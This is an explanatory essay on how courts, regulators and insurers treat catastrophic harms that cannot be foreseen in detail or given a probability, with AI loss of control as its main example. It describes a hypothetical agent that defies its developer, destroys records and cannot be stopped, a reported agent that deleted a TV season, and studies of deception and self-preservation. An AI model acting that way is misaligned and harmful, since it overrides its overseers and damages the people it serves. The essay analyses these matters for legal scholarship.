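# How Law, Ethics Review and Insurance Treat Catastrophic Harms That Cannot Be Foreseen in Detail or Quantified

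## What it means for a harm to be unforeseeable or unquantifiable

Courts, regulators, research ethics boards and insurers each take a possible harm into account only if it meets a threshold. A court hearing a negligence claim normally requires that the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place could have anticipated it. A regulator may need scientific evidence of a suspected danger before acting on it. An ethics board reviews only the risks within its remit, and an insurer needs some basis for setting a premium.

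Thresholds like these suit fires, car crashes and faulty goods, which are common and each hurt a limited number of people. They are harder to apply to catastrophic harm, meaning harm too large for whoever causes it to pay for, up to human extinction. Some such catastrophes have never happened, and nobody can describe in detail how they would come about or give them a probability that would withstand cross-examination. The difficulty is older than artificial intelligence, but the prospect of a developer losing control of an AI system has made it more pressing.

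A harm is unforeseeable if nobody could reasonably have anticipated it, and unquantifiable if people can describe it but cannot reliably estimate how likely it is. Arguments about catastrophic harms often use the two words together as if they meant the same thing.

### One failure with two endings

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and hundreds of businesses use it to manage their stock and payments. The agent then starts acting against its developer's instructions. In the limited case, it destroys records and misdirects payments until engineers shut it down, and customers lose several million dollars but nobody is hurt. In the catastrophic case, the failure is the same but the engineers fail to stop it, and people die on a scale that no court or insurer could compensate.

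The limited version is easy to imagine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server deleted a finished season of television and months of work.

Loss of control, in the plain sense, means that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user and they cannot correct or stop it. Published definitions differ on how final the loss has to be, and legislators have added their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The limited version would not count, because the engineers got control back. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026)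 applies the term once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which arguably covers both versions.

In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety lab Apollo Research sorted the scenarios in the literature by how severe they are and how hard they are to interrupt. They call a failure that does little damage and is fairly easy to contain a "deviation", which fits the limited version. The catastrophic version covers their two graver categories, "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. People can end bounded loss of control only with difficulty and perhaps with heavy losses, while strict loss of control is permanent and ends in extinction.

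The number of past cases of loss of control depends on how the term is defined. A demanding definition excludes incidents like the lost television season, so the count stays at zero no matter how many of them occur. There may be many cases under a looser definition, most of them small.

### Kind of harm and pathway

Someone who stores fireworks in a warehouse can foresee a fire, but not whether a cigarette, a faulty heater or lightning will start it. The fire is the kind of harm, and the chain of events that causes it is the pathway. Hardly anyone could predict the full pathway of an accident, so a rule that required such a prediction would excuse almost everybody. A rule that requires only foresight of the kind of harm is much easier for an injured person to satisfy.

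The more broadly one describes a kind of harm, the easier it is to foresee. Any developer could foresee "damage by an AI agent that ignores its instructions", but "mass death following a software failure" is a much narrower description. The two versions of the scenario begin identically, and a lawyer for the victims would present the catastrophic one as a larger instance of a familiar kind of harm. The developer's lawyer would call it a new kind of harm. No fact about the AI system settles which description is right, because that depends on how broadly the rule should define a kind of harm.

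### Risk and uncertainty

A harm can be quantified without foreseeing how it will come about. An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses cannot tell which of them will burn next year, or how, but it can estimate fairly well how many will. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) made the general point that a business need not foresee particular events as long as it knows all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Over many ventures, the losses become a fixed cost.

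Knight used the word "risk" only for cases where the odds can be measured. He used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of similar ones and count the results. The book's standard example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer can estimate the outcome, and may even judge how far to trust the estimate, but there are too few comparable decisions to tabulate. A dice player, by contrast, can work out the odds from general principles, and a fire insurer can get them by counting past cases.

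Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew a similar distinction. He considered the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time uncertain, and wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know." Roulette was not uncertain in this sense, and the weather was only moderately so. The war began two years later, which illustrates that an event with no calculable probability is not necessarily unlikely.

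Knightian uncertainty is the modern term for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot give them defensible probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes it from ignorance, in which people cannot name the harms they face. He adds a middle case called bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within some range.

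| Situation | Can people name the outcomes? | Can people give probabilities? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Yes | Yes | House fires in a large city |
| Bounded uncertainty | Yes | Only a range | A disaster with a chance somewhere between 1% and 5% |
| Knightian uncertainty | Yes | No | A European war, as seen from early 1937 |
| Ignorance | No | No | A new material's effects that nobody has thought to test for |

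These categories have no sharp boundaries. Knight thought that real cases range from large groups of similar fire hazards to nearly unique judgements. The limited version of the AI scenario is becoming easier to quantify as incidents accumulate. The catastrophic version is a case of Knightian uncertainty because people can name the outcome, but it also involves a fair amount of ignorance about how that outcome would happen.

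### Why a missing probability matters

People usually compare dangers by expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If a harm would cost $5 million and has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. A developer can compare that figure with the price of a safeguard, and an insurer can base a premium on it.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of, say, $10 trillion. If its yearly probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected yearly loss is $10 billion. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, the expected yearly loss is $1 million. These figures differ by a factor of ten thousand only because they use different guesses about the probability.

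History does not help much in choosing between the guesses. A catastrophe that has never happened has a recorded frequency of zero, which is compatible with any small probability and with some that are not so small. For human extinction, the recorded frequency will always be zero, because nobody would be left to record it. Laplace's rule of succession, which Keynes discussed sceptically in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), estimates a probability from an unbroken record. After *n* instances without an exception, it puts the probability that the next instance will be an exception at 1/(*n* + 2). Three years of AI agents without a catastrophe would therefore give a 1 in 5 chance of one next year. A million working sessions without a catastrophe would give a chance of about one in a million for the next session, but if agents run a million sessions a year, the yearly chance is far higher than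 that. The record gives no basis for choosing whether to count years, models or sessions.

Insurers turn chance losses into a steady cost by spreading them over many cases, but no one can spread a loss of this kind that way. Knight mentioned this exception in passing, writing that it is hard to treat a decision as one of a series when one's whole fortune or life is at stake.

Insurers can quote a price for a one-off event without measuring its probability, as Keynes explained in the *Treatise*. In August 1912, Lloyd's of London was quoting rates to insure against the election of each candidate for the American presidency: 60% for Woodrow Wilson, 30% for William Howard Taft and 20% for Theodore Roosevelt. Like a bookmaker, an underwriter who sold equal cover against all three would collect £110 for every £100 paid out, whatever the true chances were. This method requires mutually exclusive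 outcomes and a payout that somebody can afford, and catastrophic harms meet neither condition.

Some economists and statisticians reject the distinction. Milton Friedman, whom Sunstein quotes, argued that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. On this view, a developer who releases an agent shows by doing so that they believe the chance of disaster is below some level. Sunstein concedes that choices reveal beliefs but denies that this makes the beliefs well founded. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of a political scientist who, if pressed, will name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, even though nobody would act on the figure.

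Friedman may well be right about individuals, who have to choose somehow. But a judge or regulator needs more than a sincere hunch, because they must justify a figure to people who would have guessed differently.

When uncertainty is bounded, a decision may be possible without a precise probability. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting even if the benefits fall at the low end. This reasoning fails when the possible harm ranges from none to human extinction and the benefits to be weighed against it are just as hard to estimate.

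### Thresholds and weights

When nobody can measure a harm, its treatment depends on the type of rule that applies. Two English cases that Keynes discussed in the *Treatise* show the difference.

In *Sapwell v. Bass*, a breeder had a contract for the racehorse Cyllene to serve one of his mares in 1909, but the owner sold Cyllene to South America. The breeder claimed 700 guineas, based on his average profit from the horse's earlier foals. Mr Justice Jelf said that a profit would have required the stallion to be alive and well, the mare to be fertile and the foal to be healthy at birth. He considered damages that depended on weighing such chances too remote, and awarded the breeder one shilling.

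In *Chaplin v. Hicks* (1911), a woman lost her chance of winning a newspaper beauty contest because the organiser failed to give her a reasonable opportunity to attend the selection. Readers' votes had cut about 6,000 entrants to 50, including her, and the organiser was to choose 12 winners from those. Her chance of winning depended on his taste, so nobody could calculate it. The jury put her loss at £100. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Vaughan Williams said that a lack of precision did not relieve a wrongdoer of paying damages, and left the assessment to the jury.

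Jelf applied a threshold. The Court of Appeal weighed, roughly, what it could not measure. Written as arithmetic, a harm contributes *t* × *w* × *L* to a decision, where *L* is its size, *w* is the weight it gets, and *t* is 1 if the harm passes the threshold and 0 if it does not. A small weight can still leave a noticeable total when *L* is enormous. When *t* is 0, the size of the harm makes no difference, and a billion deaths count for exactly as much as a lost foal. This is why only a threshold can exclude a harm completely. (A rule that gives some class of harms a weight of zero is a threshold under another name.)

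Some thresholds are hard to spot because they are part of a weighing rule. Suppose a regulator must compare costs with expected losses, but may count only losses with a defensible probability. The whole task looks like weighing, yet the regulator cannot count a harm under Knightian uncertainty, because it has no such probability.

Still, there is a good case for thresholds, because without them anyone able to describe a big enough disaster could stop almost any activity. Even defenders of strong precaution want to exclude unrealistic threats. According to Sunstein, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner supports maximin (choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad) for certain environmental dangers, but only where the threat is credible. Sunstein points out that this is awkward, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic requires a judgement about its probability in a situation where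 supposedly nobody can make one.

### Real risk or conjecture

Experts disagree about whether a catastrophic loss of human control over AI would pass even a modest test of credibility. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it would require AI systems that have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them against human control, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. Some think AI systems will never have these capabilities, or that monitoring will detect dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible.

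Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast about existential risk from AI, which yielded 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, expects gradual development in which countermeasures keep up with each new danger. Roman Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control of a system far more capable than people would require complex software to remain free of faults forever, and that there would be no second chance after a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding is consistent with the view that more data about present systems will not by itself settle a disagreement over whether future failures are recoverable.

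The direct evidence on loss of control is suggestive but thin. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to it, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control overall "weakly plausible". They say this rating grades the evidence and is not a probability. Most of the studies' weaknesses came from artificial test settings, and the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the existing findings as evidence about component capabilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Uuk and colleagues add that, for the most dangerous properties, a fully realistic test may be impossible to run responsibly. This matters for any threshold based on proof, because the missing evidence might not appear until the harm occurred.

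Numerical estimates exist but vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, notes that estimates from subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, differ roughly tenfold. Kauk asked 241 language models a standard survey question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, with much less spread than among human experts, and most named loss of control as the most likely cause. But the models learned from overlapping bodies of text, so their answers are not independent, and they do not supply the missing data on how often such harms occur.

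Researchers disagree about the threshold for acting on such a danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, would put "speculative" risks in a separate category with lower priority. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the separate category and the lower priority. Uuk and colleagues take a position in between. They want regulators to stop holding every type of risk to the same standard of evidence, since loss of control will tend to look less well documented than dangers with simpler causes even when it is no less serious. They also warn regulators against taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence.

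## The Wagon Mound fire: negligence and the foreseeable kind of harm

Negligence law lets people claim compensation when someone else's carelessness harms them. In England and much of the Commonwealth, its leading cases on foreseeability come from a single fire in Sydney Harbour in 1951. Claims over that fire twice reached the Privy Council, the London court that then heard appeals from Australia. In the first case, the judges accepted that nobody on the ship responsible could reasonably have foreseen the fire, but in the second they decided that a competent ship's engineer should have foreseen it.

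### The spill and the first claim

In the early hours of 30 October 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into the harbour. The oil spread across the bay and collected around a timber wharf about 600 feet away, where Morts Dock & Engineering was refitting another ship. The crew sailed later that morning without trying to disperse the oil.

According to the Privy Council's *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), the dock's works manager stopped all welding when he learned of the oil. He asked the manager of the oil company's wharf whether it was safe to carry on. The answer and his own belief that furnace oil would not burn in the open reassured him, so he let the welding resume, with orders to keep anything flammable from falling into the water. On the afternoon of 1 November, molten metal from the dock's wharf set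 fire to cotton waste floating on a piece of debris. The burning cotton ignited the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

Morts Dock sued Overseas Tankship, which had chartered the *Wagon Mound*. The trial judge, Mr Justice Kinsella, found that Overseas Tankship "did not know and could not reasonably be expected to have known" that furnace oil could burn on water. It lost anyway, because the Australian courts followed a 1921 English case, *In re Polemis*. In that case, a stevedore had carelessly let a board fall into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark, lit petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. The English Court of Appeal made the charterers pay for every direct consequence of the carelessness, foreseeable or not. Under that rule, Morts Dock only had to show that the spill directly caused the fire. Mr Justice Manning, in the Australian appeal, thought that any man in the street would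 say it had.

Viscount Simonds, who gave the Privy Council's judgment, replied that the man in the street would probably have added, "I never should have thought it possible." The court rejected *Polemis* and held that liability depended on whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

Simonds thought it unjust that a slight act of carelessness with some trivial foreseeable result should make a person liable for everything that followed, however grave. The spill had done some trivial foreseeable damage by fouling the dock's slipways, though the dock claimed nothing for it. He also objected that the old *Polemis* rule could treat two neighbours differently when one careless act did them the same unforeseeable damage. If the act also did some minor foreseeable damage to the first neighbour, the first could recover for both kinds of damage and the second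 for nothing. Simonds saw no defence for this difference, so each kind of damage had to be foreseeable in its own right. The dock's claim in negligence failed.

Merrills, in *Policy and Remoteness*, finds it hard to imagine a clearer example of a policy decision than the 1961 ruling in *The Wagon Mound*. That seems right, because somebody has to bear the loss when carelessness has a surprising result. *Polemis* put that loss on the careless party, and *The Wagon Mound* moved it to the victim.

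### The same fire with different evidence

The owners of two ships damaged in the fire then sued Overseas Tankship before a different trial judge. According to H2O's *Wagon Mound No. 2*, part of an online casebook, he found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have regarded furnace oil as very difficult to ignite on water. If they had thought about it, they would have seen a fire as possible, but only in very exceptional circumstances. The judge concluded that the fire was not reasonably foreseeable and dismissed the negligence claim.

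Kinsella had found that the defendants could not have known that the oil would burn, whereas the second judge found that they would have known it could burn but would have thought it very unlikely.

Lord Reid, who gave the Privy Council's second judgment in May 1966, explained how one fire produced both findings. Morts Dock could hardly argue that the ship's engineer should have foreseen a fire, because its own manager had let men weld above the same oil. Contributory negligence was then a complete defence in New South Wales, so proving that the fire was foreseeable might have lost the dock its case. It argued instead that the spilled liquid must have been petrol. The shipowners who sued in the second case were not responsible for the welding, so they could argue fully that the fire was foreseeable. The first judgment, the leading authority on unforeseeable harm, therefore rests on a finding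 that neither party had much reason to contest.

The shipowners won. *The Wagon Mound No.2* quotes Reid as holding that the engineer ought to have known this kind of oil could burn on water, and that a vigilant engineer would have noticed such a long discharge early. He said a reasonable man would not ignore even a very unlikely fire "when it was so easy to prevent it". *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* quotes another passage, in which he said that a person may neglect a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. This applies to "a real risk", not to "a mere possibility" that would never influence a reasonable person.

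Reid was building on *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball struck a woman in the road outside a ground. Balls had left the ground only a few times in about thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club was not liable. Cricket is a lawful pastime that people value, and the club could have removed the risk only by stopping play or building much higher fences. Spilling oil, by contrast, was an offence, wasted fuel and benefited nobody.

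In 1961 the Privy Council left open whether the dock could sue in nuisance, a separate wrong under which carelessness might not matter. In 1966 it held that a claimant in nuisance, as in negligence, must show that the damage was foreseeable.

Scholars still disagree about how much of the first decision survived. In *The refreshing SCC*, an email to a discussion list for legal academics, Wright (2008) argued that the second case "gutted" the first, because if any real risk counts as foreseeable, however unlikely, hardly any damage is too surprising to recover for. In the same exchange, Robert Stevens insisted that whether the defendant wronged the claimant at all remains a separate question from how many of the resulting losses the defendant must pay for.

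For a catastrophic harm, the 1966 test is much more favourable to claimants than Kinsella's finding. Most people who warn of AI systems escaping control do not call it likely, but they do say, often in print, that it is possible. A developer could not easily compare itself to someone who had no reason to know that oil burns on water. It could still call the danger "a mere possibility", and neither judgment gives a probability at which a possibility becomes a real risk.

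### Where foreseeability enters a claim

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026), an article on AI agents and American negligence law, lists five things a claimant must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the claimant was injured, the breach in fact caused the injury, and the breach was also the "proximate" cause, meaning one close enough to the injury to make liability fair. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding three of the five.

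| Stage | Who normally decides in the United States | What must have been foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The judge | Harm to someone like the claimant, or a class of risk (courts differ) |
| Breach | The jury | A danger likely or serious enough to call for more care |
| Proximate cause, called remoteness in England | The jury | An injury of the same general nature as the one that happened |

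The dispute over whether foreseeability belongs under duty or proximate cause goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard caused a passenger's parcel of fireworks to fall and explode, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf some distance away. Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing where she was. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability under proximate cause.

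The choice matters because a judge who finds no duty can end a case before any jury hears it. Abungu reports that Arizona, Wisconsin and a few other states have removed foreseeability from the duty stage for roughly this reason, but most states have kept it. Most of the courts that kept it look at the particular injury or risk in the case, and only a handful consistently ask whether the defendant's conduct created a general range of danger.

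Breach is easier for claimants to prove. Suppose two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a letterbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but were equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. By the same reasoning, a developer who releases a poorly controlled AI agent is equally careless whether the agent deletes a customer's records or kills people.

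### How generally to describe the harm

Everything then depends on what counts as the same kind of harm, and two British decisions from 1963 show how much room that leaves.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords held the defendants liable even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because anyone could have foreseen a child burning himself on a lamp. Lord Reid said that the injuries might have differed in degree from the foreseeable ones but did not differ in kind, and that they came from "a known source of danger".

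The Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) nine months later. A factory hardened metal parts in baths of molten sodium cyanide at 800°C, and someone accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into one of them. Nobody was alarmed, since factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people, including Doughty, who had come in to deliver a message. Later experiments showed that great heat made the cover release water, which turned to steam.

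Doughty's lawyer argued that everyone knew a falling object might splash hot liquid onto bystanders, and that the eruption was just a bigger splash, which caused burns as a splash would have. The court disagreed. Lord Justice Harman thought the damage was of an entirely different kind, and Lord Pearce found it "quite unrealistic" to treat the eruption as a variant of splashing. Doughty lost the £150 that the trial judge had awarded him.

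Both claimants suffered burns. The employer in *Doughty* should have foreseen "burns from hot liquid" but could not have foreseen "burns from a chemical eruption", so liability depended on how the court described the kind of harm. A judge could have described the harm in *Hughes* just as narrowly, as "burns from exploding paraffin vapour", and the boy would have lost. Pearce tried to distinguish the cases by saying that the lamp was a known danger and the cover was not. But a bath of cyanide at 800°C was also a known danger, and he could have treated the bath, rather than the cover, as the source of danger.

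Lord Justice Diplock gave a better reason. The foreseeable splash would have reached people within about a foot of the bath. Any duty to avoid splashes existed to protect those people from splashes, and the eruption was a separate risk that the employer had no reason to guard against. This suggests choosing the description of the harm by asking which danger made the conduct careless and whether the harm that occurred is an example of it. The American Law Institute's current restatement of tort law limits liability in similar terms.

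The test helps with the earlier example of an AI agent that begins to act against its developer's instructions. Suppose the developer carelessly released the agent without a reliable way to shut it down. That safeguard matters because an agent that nobody can stop may go on doing damage. Deaths that occur because engineers cannot stop the agent look like an example of that danger, even if they far exceed what anyone had in mind. The developer would have a better defence if a working shutdown would not have prevented the deaths.

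Defendants who should have foreseen the kind of harm they caused have a weak defence if they argue only that it was larger than expected. In its first judgment the Privy Council distinguished damage of a different kind from more extensive damage of the same kind. A year later, in *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), an English court held an employer liable for a worker's death from cancer after molten metal splashed his lip. The employer should have foreseen a burn, and it did not matter that it could not have foreseen the cancer. But none of these cases involved more than a few injured people, and it is uncertain whether judges would apply the same reasoning to a million deaths.

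The nearest test came from the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), the airlines asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein, of the federal court in Manhattan, to dismiss claims by people injured on the ground and the families of those killed there. No one had deliberately flown a hijacked airliner into a building before, and the airlines argued that they could not have foreseen it. Hellerstein refused to dismiss the claims. He reasoned that a crash that kills people on the ground was a foreseeable hazard of letting hijackers take over a plane, whether or not anyone had foreseen a suicide attack. He treated the harm as a crash after a hijacking, which had happened before, rather than as an unprecedented attack on a skyscraper, as the airlines had.

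Hellerstein's ruling is encouraging for anyone who might sue over an unprecedented catastrophe, but he was only deciding whether the claims could go ahead and did not find the airlines negligent. Airlines had also spent decades screening passengers to prevent hijackings, so they already knew the broader category of harm. AI developers have a much shorter record of accidents from which a judge could draw such a category.

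### The Hand formula

A foreseeable harm does not by itself make someone negligent. The claimant must also show that the defendant should have done more to prevent it. Judge Learned Hand put this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody on board. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss, the defendant is negligent for omitting the precaution when

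*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion. The formula requires the precaution if the probability of the loss is higher than 1 in 10,000, which is the cost divided by the loss. For a catastrophic loss of control, experts might estimate the probability at anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss | Does the formula require the $1 million precaution? |
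|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | Exactly at the line |
| 1 in 100 | $100 million | Yes |

Averaging the experts' estimates does not settle whether the precaution is necessary. The ordinary average of the highest and lowest estimates is about 1 in 200, which makes the expected loss $50 million and the precaution clearly necessary. But that average depends almost entirely on the more pessimistic expert's estimate, and would barely change if the optimist said one in a billion. The geometric average, which gives equal weight to each expert's order of magnitude, is exactly 1 in 10,000, and at that probability the court still cannot decide.

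Few precautions remove a risk completely, so *P* should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. A safeguard that halves the probability is worth $1 million only if the original probability is above 1 in 5,000. The court would then need both the original probability and the size of the reduction, and nobody knows either.

The claimant has to prove negligence, so a court that cannot tell whether the defendant was negligent should find for the defendant. Applied strictly, the formula is therefore a threshold as well as a weighing rule.

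English law is less strict about numbers. Stevens calls the Hand test "nonsense", and Wright denies that Reid was balancing costs against risks in this way. On Wright's reading, people may ignore fantastic risks but need a valid reason to run small, real ones. They may not impose substantial risks, however expensive the alternative, unless benefits to those at risk justify it. A claimant would not need a precise probability under this approach. Once the danger is real, the defendant in practice has to explain why it did nothing.

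Either approach can give an answer when precautions are cheap. With a $10 billion loss and the same range of estimates, Hand's formula requires any fully effective precaution costing less than $10,000, even on the optimist's estimate. Closing a valve on the *Wagon Mound* was a precaution of this sort, and so is denying an AI agent access to systems it does not need. Delaying a valuable product for a year would be expensive for the developer and would deprive users of something they wanted, so that case would be more like the cricket club's than the oil spill.

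### Opacity as a design choice

Abungu's examples of AI harm are small in scale. In one, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In another, an agent that controls household appliances turns on a stove at night and starts a fire. In each case, the developer could say that the model's internal workings are too complex for anyone to have predicted that particular error. Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu discusses, argues that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, it is hard to see how a "reasonable person" could.

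Abungu answers that the developers chose to build such a system. They made "abstraction choices", which favoured performance over interpretability and predictability, and they gave up direct control so that agents could work on their own. It would be unfair to let them escape liability by arguing that the system was unpredictable, when their own choices made it so.

Under Abungu's proposal, courts would leave existing law alone where it already favours claimants. At the duty stage, they would no longer examine the details of each accident, and would accept as foreseeable the broad risk that autonomous agents may cause physical injury through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still look closely at the facts when deciding breach and proximate cause. The proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that plan and carry out many steps with little or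 no supervision.

Oddly, the proposal would cover the catastrophic version of the AI scenario but not the limited version, which hurts nobody. A claimant could therefore find it easier to establish a duty for the catastrophic harm, which has never happened, than for the limited kind, which already happens.

The argument from design choices is stronger for autonomy than for opacity. A developer can choose how far to require human approval for important actions or restrict what an agent can access. But no one yet knows how to build a fully interpretable system with the abilities of the best models. Abungu concedes that researchers still struggle to say what even single neurons in a large model represent, because one neuron may encode several unrelated concepts. Developers must often choose between an opaque system and none. That may be a good reason for strict liability, which makes developers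 pay for accidents even if they were not careless, but it is less clearly a reason to call the accidents foreseeable.

Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil wants judges to relax foreseeability at the proximate cause stage and hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk. Weil also proposes a new form of punitive damages. Maarten Herbosch thinks that existing negligence law needs only modest adjustment, provided that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues consider it unclear how courts will decide which injuries are unforeseeable. Abungu adds that two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

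These positions are compatible but would help claimants at different stages. Abungu's would get more cases past a judge to a jury. The jury could still reject a claim under proximate cause, and Weil's proposal would help at that point. Neither would supply the probability that Hand's formula requires at the breach stage.

### Hindsight and unlimited liability

Judges have long worried that any accident looks foreseeable once it has happened. Simonds wrote in 1961 that "after the event even a fool is wise." Defining the kind of harm too broadly would make this problem worse, because almost anything that goes wrong with an AI agent is a malfunction of some kind.

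Abungu's framework partly answers this objection. A category announced in advance does not depend on what happened in the case, so it leaves less room for hindsight than a judge's reconstruction of one accident. The breach stage deals with what a particular developer knew or should have known, and Abungu notes that American courts already tell juries at that stage to judge by the knowledge available at the time. Jurors who have just heard about a disaster may find that instruction hard to follow, but that difficulty arises in every negligence case.

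The worry about unlimited liability is harder to dismiss, and Diplock stated it well in *Doughty*. The trial judge had reasoned, much as Abungu does, that since everyone knew some substances explode in molten cyanide, the employer should have taken every possible precaution against anything of that sort falling in. Diplock objected that the factory existed to put things into molten cyanide. If the employer were liable for any explosion, even one nobody could have predicted, it could use the baths only at its own peril, and negligence would have become strict liability. A developer could make the same objection about agents, whose whole purpose is to act without step-by-step instructions.

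Abungu would reply that the proposal settles only whether a duty exists, and that a developer who took reasonable care would still win at the breach stage. The two defendants also differ, because the factory bought a standard cover from a reputable manufacturer and did nothing to make its chemistry obscure, whereas developers design the systems whose behaviour they say they cannot predict.

The proximate cause stage is the other safeguard against unlimited liability. Abungu wants the test to exclude "truly outlandish harms". This is sensible for the stove and the hospital, but after a catastrophe it would give the developer's lawyer an obvious argument, because many jurors would have considered mass death caused by a commercial software agent outlandish before it happened. If that argument succeeded, the claim would pass the duty stage but fail at proximate cause.

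## Infected blood: product liability for risks that could not be detected

Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, so it appears to make foreseeability irrelevant. Under the 1985 European product liability directive, an injured person had to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that a person was entitled to expect. Newdick (1988) noted in *The Development Risk Defence of the Consumer Protection Act 1987* that foresight of the danger was irrelevant under this test, unlike in negligence law.

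Foreseeability could still matter under the directive in two ways. The directive contained a development risk defence, which excused a producer who proved that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It also defined a defective product by the safety that people are entitled to expect, which may depend on what a producer could have known or prevented. An English court considered both the defence and the definition in a case about infected blood.

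### A known virus in an unknown bag

By 1975 doctors had recognised that something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses was infecting transfusion patients. The American company Chiron announced in May 1988 that it had identified the virus, now called hepatitis C, but England and Wales did not screen all donated blood for it until September 1991. In the meantime the transfusion service knew that some of its blood was infected but could not tell which bags.

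In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the Queen's Bench Division decided the claims of 114 people who caught hepatitis C from transfusions after 1 March 1988, when the British act implementing the directive took effect. The claimants relied on that act and did not allege negligence. The blood authority argued that the public could expect only reasonable precautions, since nobody could make blood perfectly safe and the authority had no choice about supplying it. It also relied on the development risk defence, because nobody could have detected the virus in a particular bag with the knowledge available.

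Mr Justice Burton rejected both arguments. He held that patients were entitled to expect uninfected blood because nobody had warned the public of the risk, although doctors knew of it. He also held that it was irrelevant whether the authority could have avoided the infections, since the directive existed to spare claimants from proving fault. He had heard roughly 20 days of evidence on what the authority should have done, and thought this indistinguishable from a negligence trial.

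He then held that the defence protects producers only against unknown dangers. Once anyone could have learned that some blood carried the virus, the authority supplied every bag at its own risk. The defence could therefore excuse a type of fault only until it came to light. Excusing the first accident of each type may be tolerable for ordinary goods, but when the harm is catastrophic, the first accident could cause the entire loss.

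Burton also considered the outcome if he was wrong about the law. He thought indirect tests already used abroad could have removed some infected donations, so the blood was defective from March 1988 even on the authority's approach. But he thought the infection was discoverable in individual donations only from March 1990, so the authority's reading of the defence would have excused the authority for the two years before that.

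Charles Lister warned a British health minister on the day of the judgment that the ruling created "a very strict liability regime" (*Memo from Charles Lister to Lord Hunt*, 2001). The government decided not to appeal, so as to spare the claimants further uncertainty (Hansard, *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA*, 2001). Later English judges have defined defects less strictly. In two cases about artificial hips, *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), the High Court held that whether a product's dangers were avoidable can, after all, bear on the safety people may expect.

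### Why a Dutch court excused the supplier

Courts in other countries had already faced the same combination of a familiar danger and an undetectable faulty item.

| Case | Known danger | What nobody could detect | Did the defence succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral water bottle, Germany (1995) | Reusable bottles of fizzy drink can explode | A crack in one bottle | No |
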